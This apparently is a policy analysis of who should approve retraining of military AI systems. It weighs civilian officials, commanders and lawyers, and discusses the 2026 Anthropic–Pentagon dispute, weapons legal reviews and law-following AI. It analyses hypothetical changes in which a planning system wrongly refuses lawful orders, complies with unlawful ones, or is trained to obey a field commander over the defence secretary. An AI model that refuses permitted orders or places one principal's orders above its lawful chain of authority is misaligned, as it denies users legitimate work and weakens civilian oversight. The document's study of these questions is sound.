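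Cohen gives the example of a 1941 British exercise that assumed Germany had landed five divisions on the Norfolk coast against heavy opposition. Churchill could not have run the exercise himself, but he asked how the Germans were supposed to have managed the landing, and proposed that the same officers plan a similar British landing in France. Questioning the exercise this way took persistence more than military training. An under secretary could question a test of a retrained planning system in the same way, by asking who wrote the test's unlawful orders and how obvious they were.

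Cohen picked his four leaders because they were exceptional, so their success doesn't show that an average official would improve decisions by asking probing questions. Each was also running only one war, whereas no under secretary can cross-examine the staff of every AI project at the Pentagon.

Huntington's case for leaving the means of war to officers is also weaker for a retrained model than for, say, a new infantry tactic. He trusted officers with those means because they had mastered them. A commander who has fought with a planning system for a year knows how the old version behaves but has not mastered the new one, and the engineers who trained it may not work for the armed forces.

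### How the three changes divide

Change A, which teaches a recogniser to identify tanks covered with tyres, looks like a question of means. Suppose the recogniser flies in a drone that attacks without further input. For each object it estimates a probability p that the object is a tank. Let B be the benefit of destroying a tank and H the harm of destroying something else, in the same units. On average, an attack does more good than harm if

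p · B > (1 − p) · H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

If a mistake is as bad as a hit is good, the drone should attack whenever p is above 0.5. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9. Engineers can measure how accurate p is, and a commander can judge how much one more destroyed tank matters to the battle. H is harder to set, because it includes the deaths of farmers and perhaps an ally's decision to close its bases in protest. How much of that harm to accept for the war's aims is a political question, within legal limits.

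Civilians need to see the errors that a threshold produces after each substantial retraining, as well as the threshold itself. If retraining also raises the scores of tyre-covered silage heaps, the drone will attack more farms even though the threshold stays at 0.9. A civilian who approved that number has not approved the risk that the retrained drone poses. Huntington's division, in which civilians set the acceptable risk and the commander and engineers keep within it, almost works here, but the need to review errors after retraining supports Cohen.

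Change B, which makes the planning system refuse fewer doubtful orders, involves a similar trade-off. With the invented figures used earlier, the system refuses about 27.5 fewer plainly lawful or merely doubtful orders a month and complies with 0.45 more manifestly unlawful ones. The force therefore avoids about 61 refusals for each extra manifestly unlawful order the system helps carry out. A commander can estimate how much time avoiding those refusals would save. Command experience does not help much in deciding whether saving that time could justify helping with a crime, and a lawyer may well answer that nobody is entitled to make the trade.

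Change C is almost entirely about authority. It would have the system follow the field commander over the defence secretary's standing directive. That might make strikes faster, and it might also lead to the destruction of a dam, but those effects matter less than the transfer of power. Huntington and Cohen both put the civilian leadership above the commander, so they would agree that the commander who gains from this change should not be the one to approve it.

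### What civilian officials can judge

Senior civilian officials should know what the government wants from a war, so they can see risks in a change that a unit in the field might miss. For example, suppose a change makes a drone more likely to mistake a neutral neighbour's tanks for the enemy's. The local commander may consider the error rare and tolerable, but an official who knows that the neighbour is close to entering the war may consider the same error rate far too high.

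Civilian officials can also judge how much civilian harm the country will tolerate for a given purpose, and who should be able to command what. An official can't get these judgments wrong in the way an engineer can get a measurement wrong, because they are not technical findings. Officials' claim to make them comes from holding office under an elected President and answering to Congress. Some theorists go further and argue that civilians are entitled to decide even when they decide badly.

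Test evidence is harder for civilian officials to judge. An under secretary may be reassured to read that the retrained planner refused all 20 unlawful orders in a test, without realising that a worse version could easily pass so short a test. Battlefield behaviour is harder still, because an official in Washington has rarely watched the system work amid smoke and jamming with tired operators.

It matters whether the civilian who signs is an appointee or a career official. The President chooses appointees, and he or a successor can remove them. Career officials are permanent civil servants, including test engineers, statisticians and intelligence analysts who may have worked on similar systems for decades. A career tester is far better placed than an appointee to tell whether a model's refusals have really changed, but has no mandate to decide how many civilian deaths a mission justifies.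 The appointee should therefore sign, based on evidence written up by the career official, with the tester's own conclusion attached unedited. Otherwise an appointee who wants the change can summarise the test in a way that favours it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about who may decide what a model refuses to do when a private company trained it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest public account of it in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy permitted uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025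 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's main claim, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department, was that its limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a technical judgement that the developer is well placed to make. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is mostly a political judgement, and knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority over it, although the company can still decline to sell.

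Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. He wrote that the Commander-in-Chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a force cannot plan confidently around a system whose supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

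When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation, and said the company had asked for an approval role in the operational decision chain. He later said the second claim was based on a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had said the department would need to call it in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

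The uncontested facts show that "refusal" covered several different things. The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not monitor compliance. Claude Gov's monitoring software scored prompts for risk but could not intervene. Only training could make the model itself decline a task, and Anthropic could not retrain a model that the department had already installed. To change the model's behaviour, the company had to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving it for operational use. The department therefore already had the power to reject a retrained version, and expected to use that power based on its own tests.

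In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. This matters for joint approval because Michael is a signatory of the senior review, as is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who had jointly recommended the designation. The memo shows that a senior post with "engineering" in its title doesn't guarantee that the holder's technical claims will withstand scrutiny, but a single memo written during an angry contract dispute doesn't establish that such officials usually misread technical evidence.

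Courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the designation that relied on a procurement statute about sabotage by an "adversary". She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but noted that the department remains free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

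In the appeals court's ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He concluded that the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they were irrelevant. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*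 (2026).

There was little evidence of actual refusals. The majority cited an agency whose researchers had found that Claude would not answer their questions. This seems to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention episode that Lin also described, in which the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. A refusal that a supplier soon corrects for a health agency is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in combat. But the department only had to show that its concern was reasonable, not that a failure was likely, and judges tend to give it a lot of latitude during a war.

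Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks one is likely because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, including a ban on any business between Anthropic and defence contractors.

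Neither court had to decide who inside the government should approve a change to a model's refusals, but the appeals court's ruling could make that question more pressing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials argued, in a brief supporting Anthropic, that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. If they are right, suppliers will deliver models that refuse less, and the department's own approvers will be the main people left to insist that a planning system decline unlawful orders.

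### What commanders can judge

A commander can judge whether a change helps the mission. In Change A, the commander knows how many disguised tanks are getting through, what they do next, and whether the unit has another way to find them. Without that knowledge, an engineer's report that the recogniser now identifies 90% of such tanks, up from 60%, is of little use. If the enemy has only a dozen tanks left, the improvement may not justify any new risk to farms.

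Commanders also have reason to care about predictability because they must place their own troops near the system. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A retrained system can be better on average and still be harder to work with. Crews who learned to double-check every object under tyres may keep doing so and lose the benefit of the update, or stop checking and miss new errors.

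Third, a commander can assess whether a change fits with tactics. A planning system that answers doubtful orders in seconds changes how a headquarters works. Staff who used to call the lawyer after a refusal may no longer have a prompt to do so. An approver who has run such a headquarters is more likely to notice this than a civilian or an engineer.

A commander's interest is a weaker guide on refusals. Every refusal delays the commander and sometimes means losing the target, while the benefits of a justified refusal go mostly to people the commander never meets. Experience also misleads. In the invented figures, a headquarters that never issues a manifestly unlawful order would see its refusals fall from 46 a month to about 18 after Change B. It would see none of the change in the bottom row of that table, because it never gives the system manifestly unlawful orders. Its commander could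 use the retrained planner for a year and honestly report that it had only improved.

Commanders also have interests that make them cautious about a system that fires at the wrong things. They may be legally liable for what their forces do, friendly fire kills their own people, and an atrocity can wreck a campaign. They are probably less cautious about a planner that only drafts options, since a human still gives the final order and the harm from a bad plan is easier to blame on someone else.

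### What officers report about trusting AI

Surveys give some evidence of how officers weigh these interests. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, ran a survey experiment at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students are mostly experienced officers heading for senior posts. He used a *conjoint* design, showing the officers hypothetical systems whose features varied at random so that he could estimate how much each feature affected their answers. Officers trusted systems more when they were non-lethal, precise and under human oversight. They also gave weight to whether a system protected civilians and their own forces, whether it accomplished its mission, and whether its use was under international oversight.

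Civilian protection and outside oversight affected officers' trust, which would be unexpected if they cared only about getting more done. This is some evidence against the view that officers would approve any change that made a system more compliant. But the respondents were rating imaginary systems in a college, where caution had no consequences for them. A commander who has just lost a target because a system refused may rate the same features differently. The experiment also measured trust in systems as described and did not examine whether officers could tell from test results that retraining had changed a system.

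Earlier research suggests that people nearer the fighting can be warier of drones than their institutions are. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. Many preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly troops were under fire. The drones had human pilots, so this was not distrust of AI. Still, the finding suggests that "the commander's view" of a change may depend a lot on which commander is consulted under an approval rule.

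### Which commander should sign

In the United States, there are three main candidates for the military approver. The first is the user, the combatant commander whose forces will use the retrained system in combat. The second is the force provider, the military service that trains and equips those forces, such as the Army. The third is the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Vice Chairman already signs the senior review.

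The user is the natural signatory for Change A because it knows most about how the change affects the mission and has to operate with the result. But several combatant commands may share a model. A version that works well against disguised tanks in Europe could do worse in a Middle Eastern desert, so the European commander's signature should not bind forces elsewhere. Either each command approves the version its own forces will run, which creates more versions, or one command signs for all and the others must be able to keep the old version.

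The force provider can judge whether crews have trained with the new version and whether the service can maintain it. But a service that has paid for an update and promised it by a certain date has a strong reason to call it ready. The Joint Staff has less at stake and can compare the needs of different commands, though it doesn't fight with the system or train anyone to use it. Its signature is therefore probably most useful when two commands want different things.

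For Change B, the user should describe the problems that existing refusals cause, but should not be the only officer to vouch for the new refusal rates, because a user's experience provides little evidence about unlawful orders. For Change C, the user is an interested party, so their consent gives an approver almost no information, and the defence secretary should decide.

### One command as developer and user

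This assumes that users and developers are different people. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that could combine the two roles. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's 12th combatant command. It would put the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", meaning the kind of power over equipment, budgets and careers that a service such as the Navy normally has.

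The planners have set a fast schedule. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they intend to confer with Congress on the command's authorities by the end of December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

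Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. But according to the National Law Review, the President can create the command under an existing section of title 10 and notify Congress within 60 days, though its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second reading fits the way Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. Under that reading, the command could exist before Congress has settled who approves changes to its systems.

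Part of the combination already exists. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's order to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. According to the National Law Review, that office handles technology development and developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification. A separate Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare handles training, deployment and operational testing, which checks whether troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions. The group that wants to deploy a retrained drone therefore also runs its last test.

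The Senate's rival proposal would also let the new command test its own systems. Section 917 of the armed services committee's bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and operational test authority, but narrower acquisition powers than the Pentagon wants. In 1983 Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it doubted that the services were testing their own weapons rigorously enough. The new command's tests would be less worrying if that office could still repeat them and publish any differences in the results.

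Letting one command both develop and use the systems has advantages. The crews who notice the tyre-covered tanks could work directly with the engineers who retrain the recogniser, and a correction that now passes through several organisations might then take only days. The command would also suffer the consequences of its own bad updates, so it would have a better incentive to get them right than a distant supplier has.

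A single command, however, would reduce the two military judgements in joint approval to one. The same headquarters would state, as force provider, that a version is ready and, as user, that it helps the mission. Its commander's reputation would depend on fielding drones quickly. Change C would also be more tempting, because a command that trains every drone could teach them to put its orders ahead of those of the regional commander they are supposed to support. It might do so while intending only to simplify the ranking.

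Special Operations Command, whose budget and buying powers Hegseth cited as a model, offers a possible remedy. It develops equipment for its own forces, but those forces usually serve abroad under a regional combatant commander. If the new command works the same way, the regional commander would be a user separate from the developer and could sign for the military. If the new command runs its own operations worldwide, the rule would have to name an officer outside it, such as the Vice Chairman, so that the developer doesn't approve its own work.

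The services are moving in the same direction. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single acquisition executive for autonomy. Several kinds of autonomous systems are due in the field by fiscal 2028. A rule that relied on the Army as an independent force provider would therefore also depend on who in the Army signs the approval.

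### Who can answer which question

The table lists the questions that someone approving retraining would need to answer. "With help" means the person can reach a sound answer if a suitable expert explains the evidence. The commander is the user of the system, and the career official is a civilian tester with access to both versions of the model.

| Question | Civilian appointee | Career test official | Commander who uses the system |
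|---|---|---|---|
| How much civilian harm is acceptable for this purpose? | Yes, within the law | No | No, but can estimate what the mission gains |
| Could the change draw in another country? | With help from intelligence and regional experts | No | With help |
| Whose orders should the system follow in a conflict? | Yes, if the appointee is the secretary or acts for him | No | No, as an interested party |
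| Does the change help the mission? | With help | With help | Yes |
| Does it fit the unit's tactics and training? | No | With help | Yes |
| Have the error rates on targets changed? | With help | Yes | With help |
| Does the system still refuse manifestly unlawful orders? | With help | With help from lawyers in writing the test orders | With help, and not from experience alone |
| Did retraining alter behaviour that nobody meant to change? | With help | Yes, for behaviour that the tests cover | With help |
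| How will the system act in situations unlike any in the tests? | No | No | No |

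## What military lawyers can judge

Some retraining would be unlawful even if a commander wanted it and a civilian approved it, such as training a recogniser to report ambulances as targets. Lawyers already review weapons before a force fields them, so that review is a natural place for a lawyer to approve or reject retraining. But in that review, lawyers mostly assess whether a force could ever use the weapon lawfully, which is a different question from whether a particular retraining is lawful.

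### How a weapons legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined the treaty, and scholars disagree about whether the duty binds it anyway as customary law, which arises from what states do because they believe the law requires it. McKee and Colclough write in their Lieber Institute article that Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary, although other duties imply some responsibility to check weapons. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Article 36 is arguably customary.

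American practice doesn't depend on the answer. In its reply to a questionnaire from a Stockholm research institute, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) traced its reviews back to the First World War, when Army lawyers advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. The department has required written reviews since at least 1974, three years before the treaty.

Two current rules matter most for the U.S. Army. Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. It dates from July 2020 and was still in force in August 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), sets out the Army's procedure and also covers cyber weapons and off-the-shelf purchases. The National Security Law Division conducts the reviews for the Judge Advocate General,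 the Army's most senior uniformed lawyer.

The reviewer asks three questions:

- Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering beyond what military necessity justifies?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, like the bombs that Japan attached to free-floating balloons in the Second World War?
- Does it belong to a class that the law specifically prohibits, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently?

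If the answer to all three is no, the reviewer looks for legal restrictions on that type of weapon and checks the planned use against them. The reviewer may recommend training or rules of engagement but can't impose them alone. When the Stockholm institute asked whether the reviewer's decision is binding, the U.S. Department of Defense replied that the lawyer gives a legal opinion, and that acquiring a weapon in breach of international law would be inconsistent with department policy. A negative opinion would therefore be hard to ignore, but the department did not call it a veto.

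### When retraining needs a new review

If new weights count as a modification, Directive 2311.01 seems to require a review after every retraining. The Army's threshold is higher. According to McKee and Colclough, an earlier opinion stops being valid once soldiers alter a fielded system enough to substantially change its intended use or expected effects.

In Change A, the intended use is still to destroy tanks. The effects change if the recogniser also starts reporting silage heaps, but nobody will anticipate that without testing for it. So engineers who test a new version less carefully are less likely to trigger a legal review of it.

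McKee and Colclough don't claim to know whether retraining counts as a "substantial modification", and they urge the Army to define the term more strictly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that any update or retraining that changes a system's behaviour after the review should renew the duty to review it, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers reviewed. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, thinks such worries are often overstated, since altering individual weights does not fundamentally change what a model does. But he agrees that it is unclear when the duty arises if the weights shift gradually.

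Some states and scholars would repeat the review after any upgrade that changes a weapon's combat performance. This rule would cover Change A, which is meant to find more tanks, even if nobody had looked for side effects. It works less well for Change B, which makes a planning system refuse fewer doubtful orders. It would be better to test that system on a fixed set of orders that lawyers had helped to write, and to repeat the review whenever the refusal rate on any class of order changed by more than an agreed amount.

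Behaviour can also change without retraining. Kwik imagines a language model that advises officers on targets. Officers under pressure phrase their questions urgently, the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy, and it misidentifies civilians as targets. Assaad and Dorsey give a real example of what they call "intention creep". Project Maven, a Pentagon system, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. A rule that applied only to retraining would miss both cases, which is one reason these writers favour repeated reviews.

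McKee and Colclough worry most that a single central office cannot keep pace when forces may need to update a recogniser within hours. More frequent reviews would add to this problem. (The Pentagon has since set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons.) McKee and Colclough make three suggestions. Lawyers in combat units could write preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval. Headquarters could review the basic version of a system and let commanders and lawyers in each theatre review modifications to it. The third suggestion is a faster review board at headquarters, with AI helping to decide which cases come first.

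Delegation to the theatre fits Change A well. A lawyer stationed there can find out whether local farmers keep tyres on their silage. McKee was the Army's judge advocate for Europe and Africa when he wrote the article, so he knows the work. But a theatre lawyer works every day with the commander who wants the update, and may have no tester to call on. The Army could reasonably delegate changes to what a system recognises but keep changes to what it refuses, or whom it obeys, at headquarters. The changes kept at headquarters are rarely a response to a new enemy trick, so they can usually wait.

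### How a lawful weapon can still behave badly

Suppose that 2 in every 100 attacks by a drone hit a farm instead of a tank, and that Change A raises this to 8. Both versions would probably pass the review, because it checks whether lawful use is possible, not how often it happens, which depends on the drone's disposition. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if using it would necessarily break the rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians or on proportionality, and a drone that hits tanks 92 times in 100 doesn't meet that description.

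The U.S. Department of Defense explains that targeting law generally doesn't determine whether a weapon is lawful. An Air Force instruction that it cites leaves legal issues about a weapon's use to the unit operating it. This division makes sense for a rifle, because the soldier picks the target, but an autonomous drone makes part of that choice itself. The lawyer reviewing the drone leaves targeting to the unit, but the unit can't see how the drone's recogniser distinguishes tanks from other objects, so perhaps neither will examine the disposition closely.

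Reviewers can consider error rates in some ways. The department's reply also cites a Navy instruction that required developers to compare a new weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons lawyers had already reviewed. A lawyer could ask for the same comparison between the old and retrained recognisers. But none of the three questions sets a limit on how much errors may increase. Assaad and Dorsey similarly argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the greater problem is how forces use them, including the speed and volume at which they produce targets.

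Planning systems may fall outside the review, because lawyers still debate whether decision-support software is a weapon, means or method of warfare. Kwik assumes that it should be reviewed but does not try to settle the question. American policy, as the department described it in 2017, did not require a review of new methods of warfare as such, although lawyers advised on them where appropriate.

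Another rule comes closer by requiring combatant commanders to have legal advisers review all their plans, directives and rules of engagement. If someone wrote Change C into a directive, requiring planners to follow the field commander over the defence secretary, a lawyer would have to review it. But if engineers trained the same preference into the planning system, a lawyer might see only the plans it produced.

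### What soldiers must refuse

The law on obedience seems a better guide than the weapons review to what a planning system should refuse. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order. Courts presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it bears the risk of being wrong. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

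Obeying an order is a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful or the soldier knew it was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, argued that he had followed orders. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction because anyone of ordinary understanding would have known that an order to kill unresisting civilians was illegal.

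Some orders are unlawful but not manifestly so, and a reasonable soldier could miss the problem. A soldier who obeys such an order usually has a defence, but one who refuses it goes free only if a military judge later agrees that it was unlawful. The law therefore favours obedience in doubtful cases, which gives Change B some support. A force might reasonably want its planning system to treat doubtful orders as a good officer would, by asking a question and then usually carrying them out.

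The analogy is weaker in other respects. The law influences soldiers partly by threatening to punish them, which has no effect on a planning system. Every copy of a retrained model may also misjudge an order in the same way, whereas a soldier's misjudgment is a single mistake. Both differences are reasons to hold the system to a higher standard than the soldier, at least for manifestly unlawful orders.

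A political dispute soon showed how differently people can apply this law. On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence agencies, published a video telling service members that they can and must refuse illegal orders. They did not identify a specific order. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who as a retired Navy captain is still subject to military law. In its statement, the Pentagon reminded troops that they must obey lawful orders and that orders are presumed lawful.

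In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued. On 10 February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict lawmakers over the video. Two days later Judge Richard Leon barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his case continued, ruling that it had probably violated his right to free speech. Hegseth said the government would appeal. Neither the grand jury nor Leon had to decide whether any actual order was unlawful.

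Each side had correctly quoted part of the same law. The lawmakers stressed the duty to refuse unlawful orders, and the Pentagon stressed the presumption that orders are lawful. A planning system trained mainly on examples of refusal would have a different disposition from one trained mainly on examples of presuming lawfulness. A lawyer can make sure the training data include both, but the law doesn't specify the proportions.

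### How many wrong refusals one crime is worth

Suppose engineers offer three versions of the planning system for Change B. Of the 12,000 orders the system receives in a year, 11,880 are lawful and 60 are manifestly unlawful. The other 60 are unlawful in ways that are easy to miss, and the example leaves them out.

| Version (invented figures) | Lawful orders wrongly refused per year | Manifestly unlawful orders obeyed per year |
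|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 119 (1%) | 6 (10%) |
| Middle | 475 (4%) | 1.2 (2%) |
| Strict | 1,782 (15%) | 0.3 (0.5%) |

The middle version wrongly refuses 356 more lawful orders than the lenient one and obeys 4.8 fewer unlawful orders, or about 74 more wrong refusals for each unlawful order avoided. The strict version wrongly refuses 1,307 more lawful orders than the middle one and obeys 0.9 fewer unlawful orders, or about 1,450 more wrong refusals for each unlawful order avoided. If C is the harm of helping with a manifestly unlawful order and c is the harm of wrongly refusing a lawful one, the middle version is better than the lenient one when C/c is above 74, and the strict version is better than the middle one only when C/c is above 1,450.

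A lawyer can state the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders with complete confidence. Taken alone, that duty favours the strict version, but the duty to obey lawful orders counts against it. A court-martial judges how one person responded to one order after the event, so it never has to express the balance between the two duties as a ratio. Whoever approves a version of the planning system, however, chooses in advance how often it will refuse lawful orders and how often it will obey manifestly unlawful ones.

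Courts and legislatures often make such trade-offs. They settled on proof beyond reasonable doubt, for instance, which accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison, and an individual prosecutor can't change that standard. No court or legislature has set an equivalent standard for a machine's refusals, so a lawyer who picked 74 or 1,450 would be making policy.

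The right ratio also depends on facts outside the law. A wrong refusal may cause a delay of a few minutes, or it may leave troops without support or hold up an evacuation of civilians. It also matters what happens after the system complies, because the officers who read its plans have their own duty to refuse unlawful ones. If they stop nine in ten of the unlawful plans, the strict version prevents only 0.09 more crimes a year than the middle one, and it makes about 14,500 more wrong refusals for each additional crime it prevents. If the officers have come to trust the system and stop hardly any, that figure stays close to 1,450.

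A lawyer can still decide which test orders are manifestly unlawful, which few engineers are qualified to do. A lawyer can also reject any version chosen because it complies with criminal orders. Finally, a lawyer can offer to read the orders that the system declines, so that a wrong refusal becomes a short delay. The middle version would send the lawyer about nine lawful orders a week, plus roughly one that is manifestly unlawful. The strict version would send about 34 lawful ones. By reducing the harm of wrong refusals, this review might do more to make a cautious system acceptable than any argument about the ratio.

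### Law-following AI

Some legal scholars want developers to build refusal of illegal acts into AI systems generally. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) predict that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. They propose designing agents to obey the law, even when an illegal action would benefit the person instructing them.

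Their legal model is the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains, agency law assumes that agents keep their own duty to obey the law, partly so that the people they work for can't profit by passing the harm on to others. Soldiers are in a similar position. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the idea to governments in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, arguing that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. Under that principle, nobody should field the retrained system in Change B until tests show that it still refuses criminal orders.

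One objection is that laws written for people may not fit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale, and that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI. This matters in war, where the same strike can be a crime or a mistake depending on what the commander intended. A defender can reply that a planning system only has to recognise an order that a human could not lawfully carry out, which doesn't require intentions of its own. That reply works for an order to shoot prisoners, but much less well for proportionality, which depends on how much civilian harm and military advantage the commander expected.

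The planning system can also misjudge an order because it lacks relevant facts. An order to attack a hospital looks manifestly unlawful, but a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning to stop, and the system may have no record of the warning. An order to attack a warehouse looks routine if the system lacks the information that families are sheltering inside. The system should request more information before it refuses or complies, but this only helps if the person who answers is honest.

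The Pentagon might also object that a law-following system gives someone outside the chain of command power over operations, which it accused Anthropic of seeking. The proposal is narrower than the limits in that dispute, because the system would refuse only what the law already forbids, and nobody in the chain of command has authority to order a crime. But somebody has to turn the law into training examples, and a supplier's engineers could put a good deal of their own opinion into examples where the law is unclear. A military lawyer's approval may be most useful here, because the lawyer can read and correct the examples before training starts.

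Advocates have made fairly modest claims for the idea. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology. In military planning systems, the case for it is strong when orders are manifestly unlawful, where lawyers largely agree and the missing facts rarely matter. The case is much weaker for the doubtful orders that Change B mainly concerns.

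### Whether the lawyers are free to disagree

A lawyer's signature is a weak safeguard if refusing to sign could end the lawyer's career. Since 2004, federal law has barred any officer or employee of the Department of Defense from interfering with the Judge Advocates General's ability to give independent legal advice to their services' leaders. The same protection covers judge advocates who advise commanders. Congress passed the law after years of friction between the department's uniformed and civilian lawyers. In 2003, for example, senior judge advocates had objected to the Justice Department's legal arguments for harsh interrogation methods.

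The department's general counsel, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, is its chief legal officer and gives guidance on weapons reviews. When President George W. Bush signed the 2004 law, he said the executive branch would read it consistently with the general counsel's power to give legal opinions that bind all the department's lawyers, including those in uniform. On that reading, a judge advocate can still tell the Secretary that Change B is unlawful, but the general counsel can overrule that opinion.

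The law protects military lawyers' advice but does not guarantee their jobs. On 21 February 2025 Hegseth announced he was seeking new Judge Advocates General for the Army, Navy and Air Force. He removed those serving in the Army and Air Force, and the Navy's had recently retired. He complained that a small, insulated group of officers had been choosing one another for these jobs, and told reporters he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

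These are different reasons. A President may lawfully choose his senior officers, and a corps that picks its own leaders can become complacent, so new people might make it more independent. The complaint about roadblocks is harder to defend, because a lawyer who thinks an order is illegal is supposed to get in its way. Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who used to work at the Pentagon, argued that people planning to break the law begin by getting rid of lawyers who might slow them down. Other critics worried less about the fired officers than about the lawyers below them, who might now keep their doubts to themselves.

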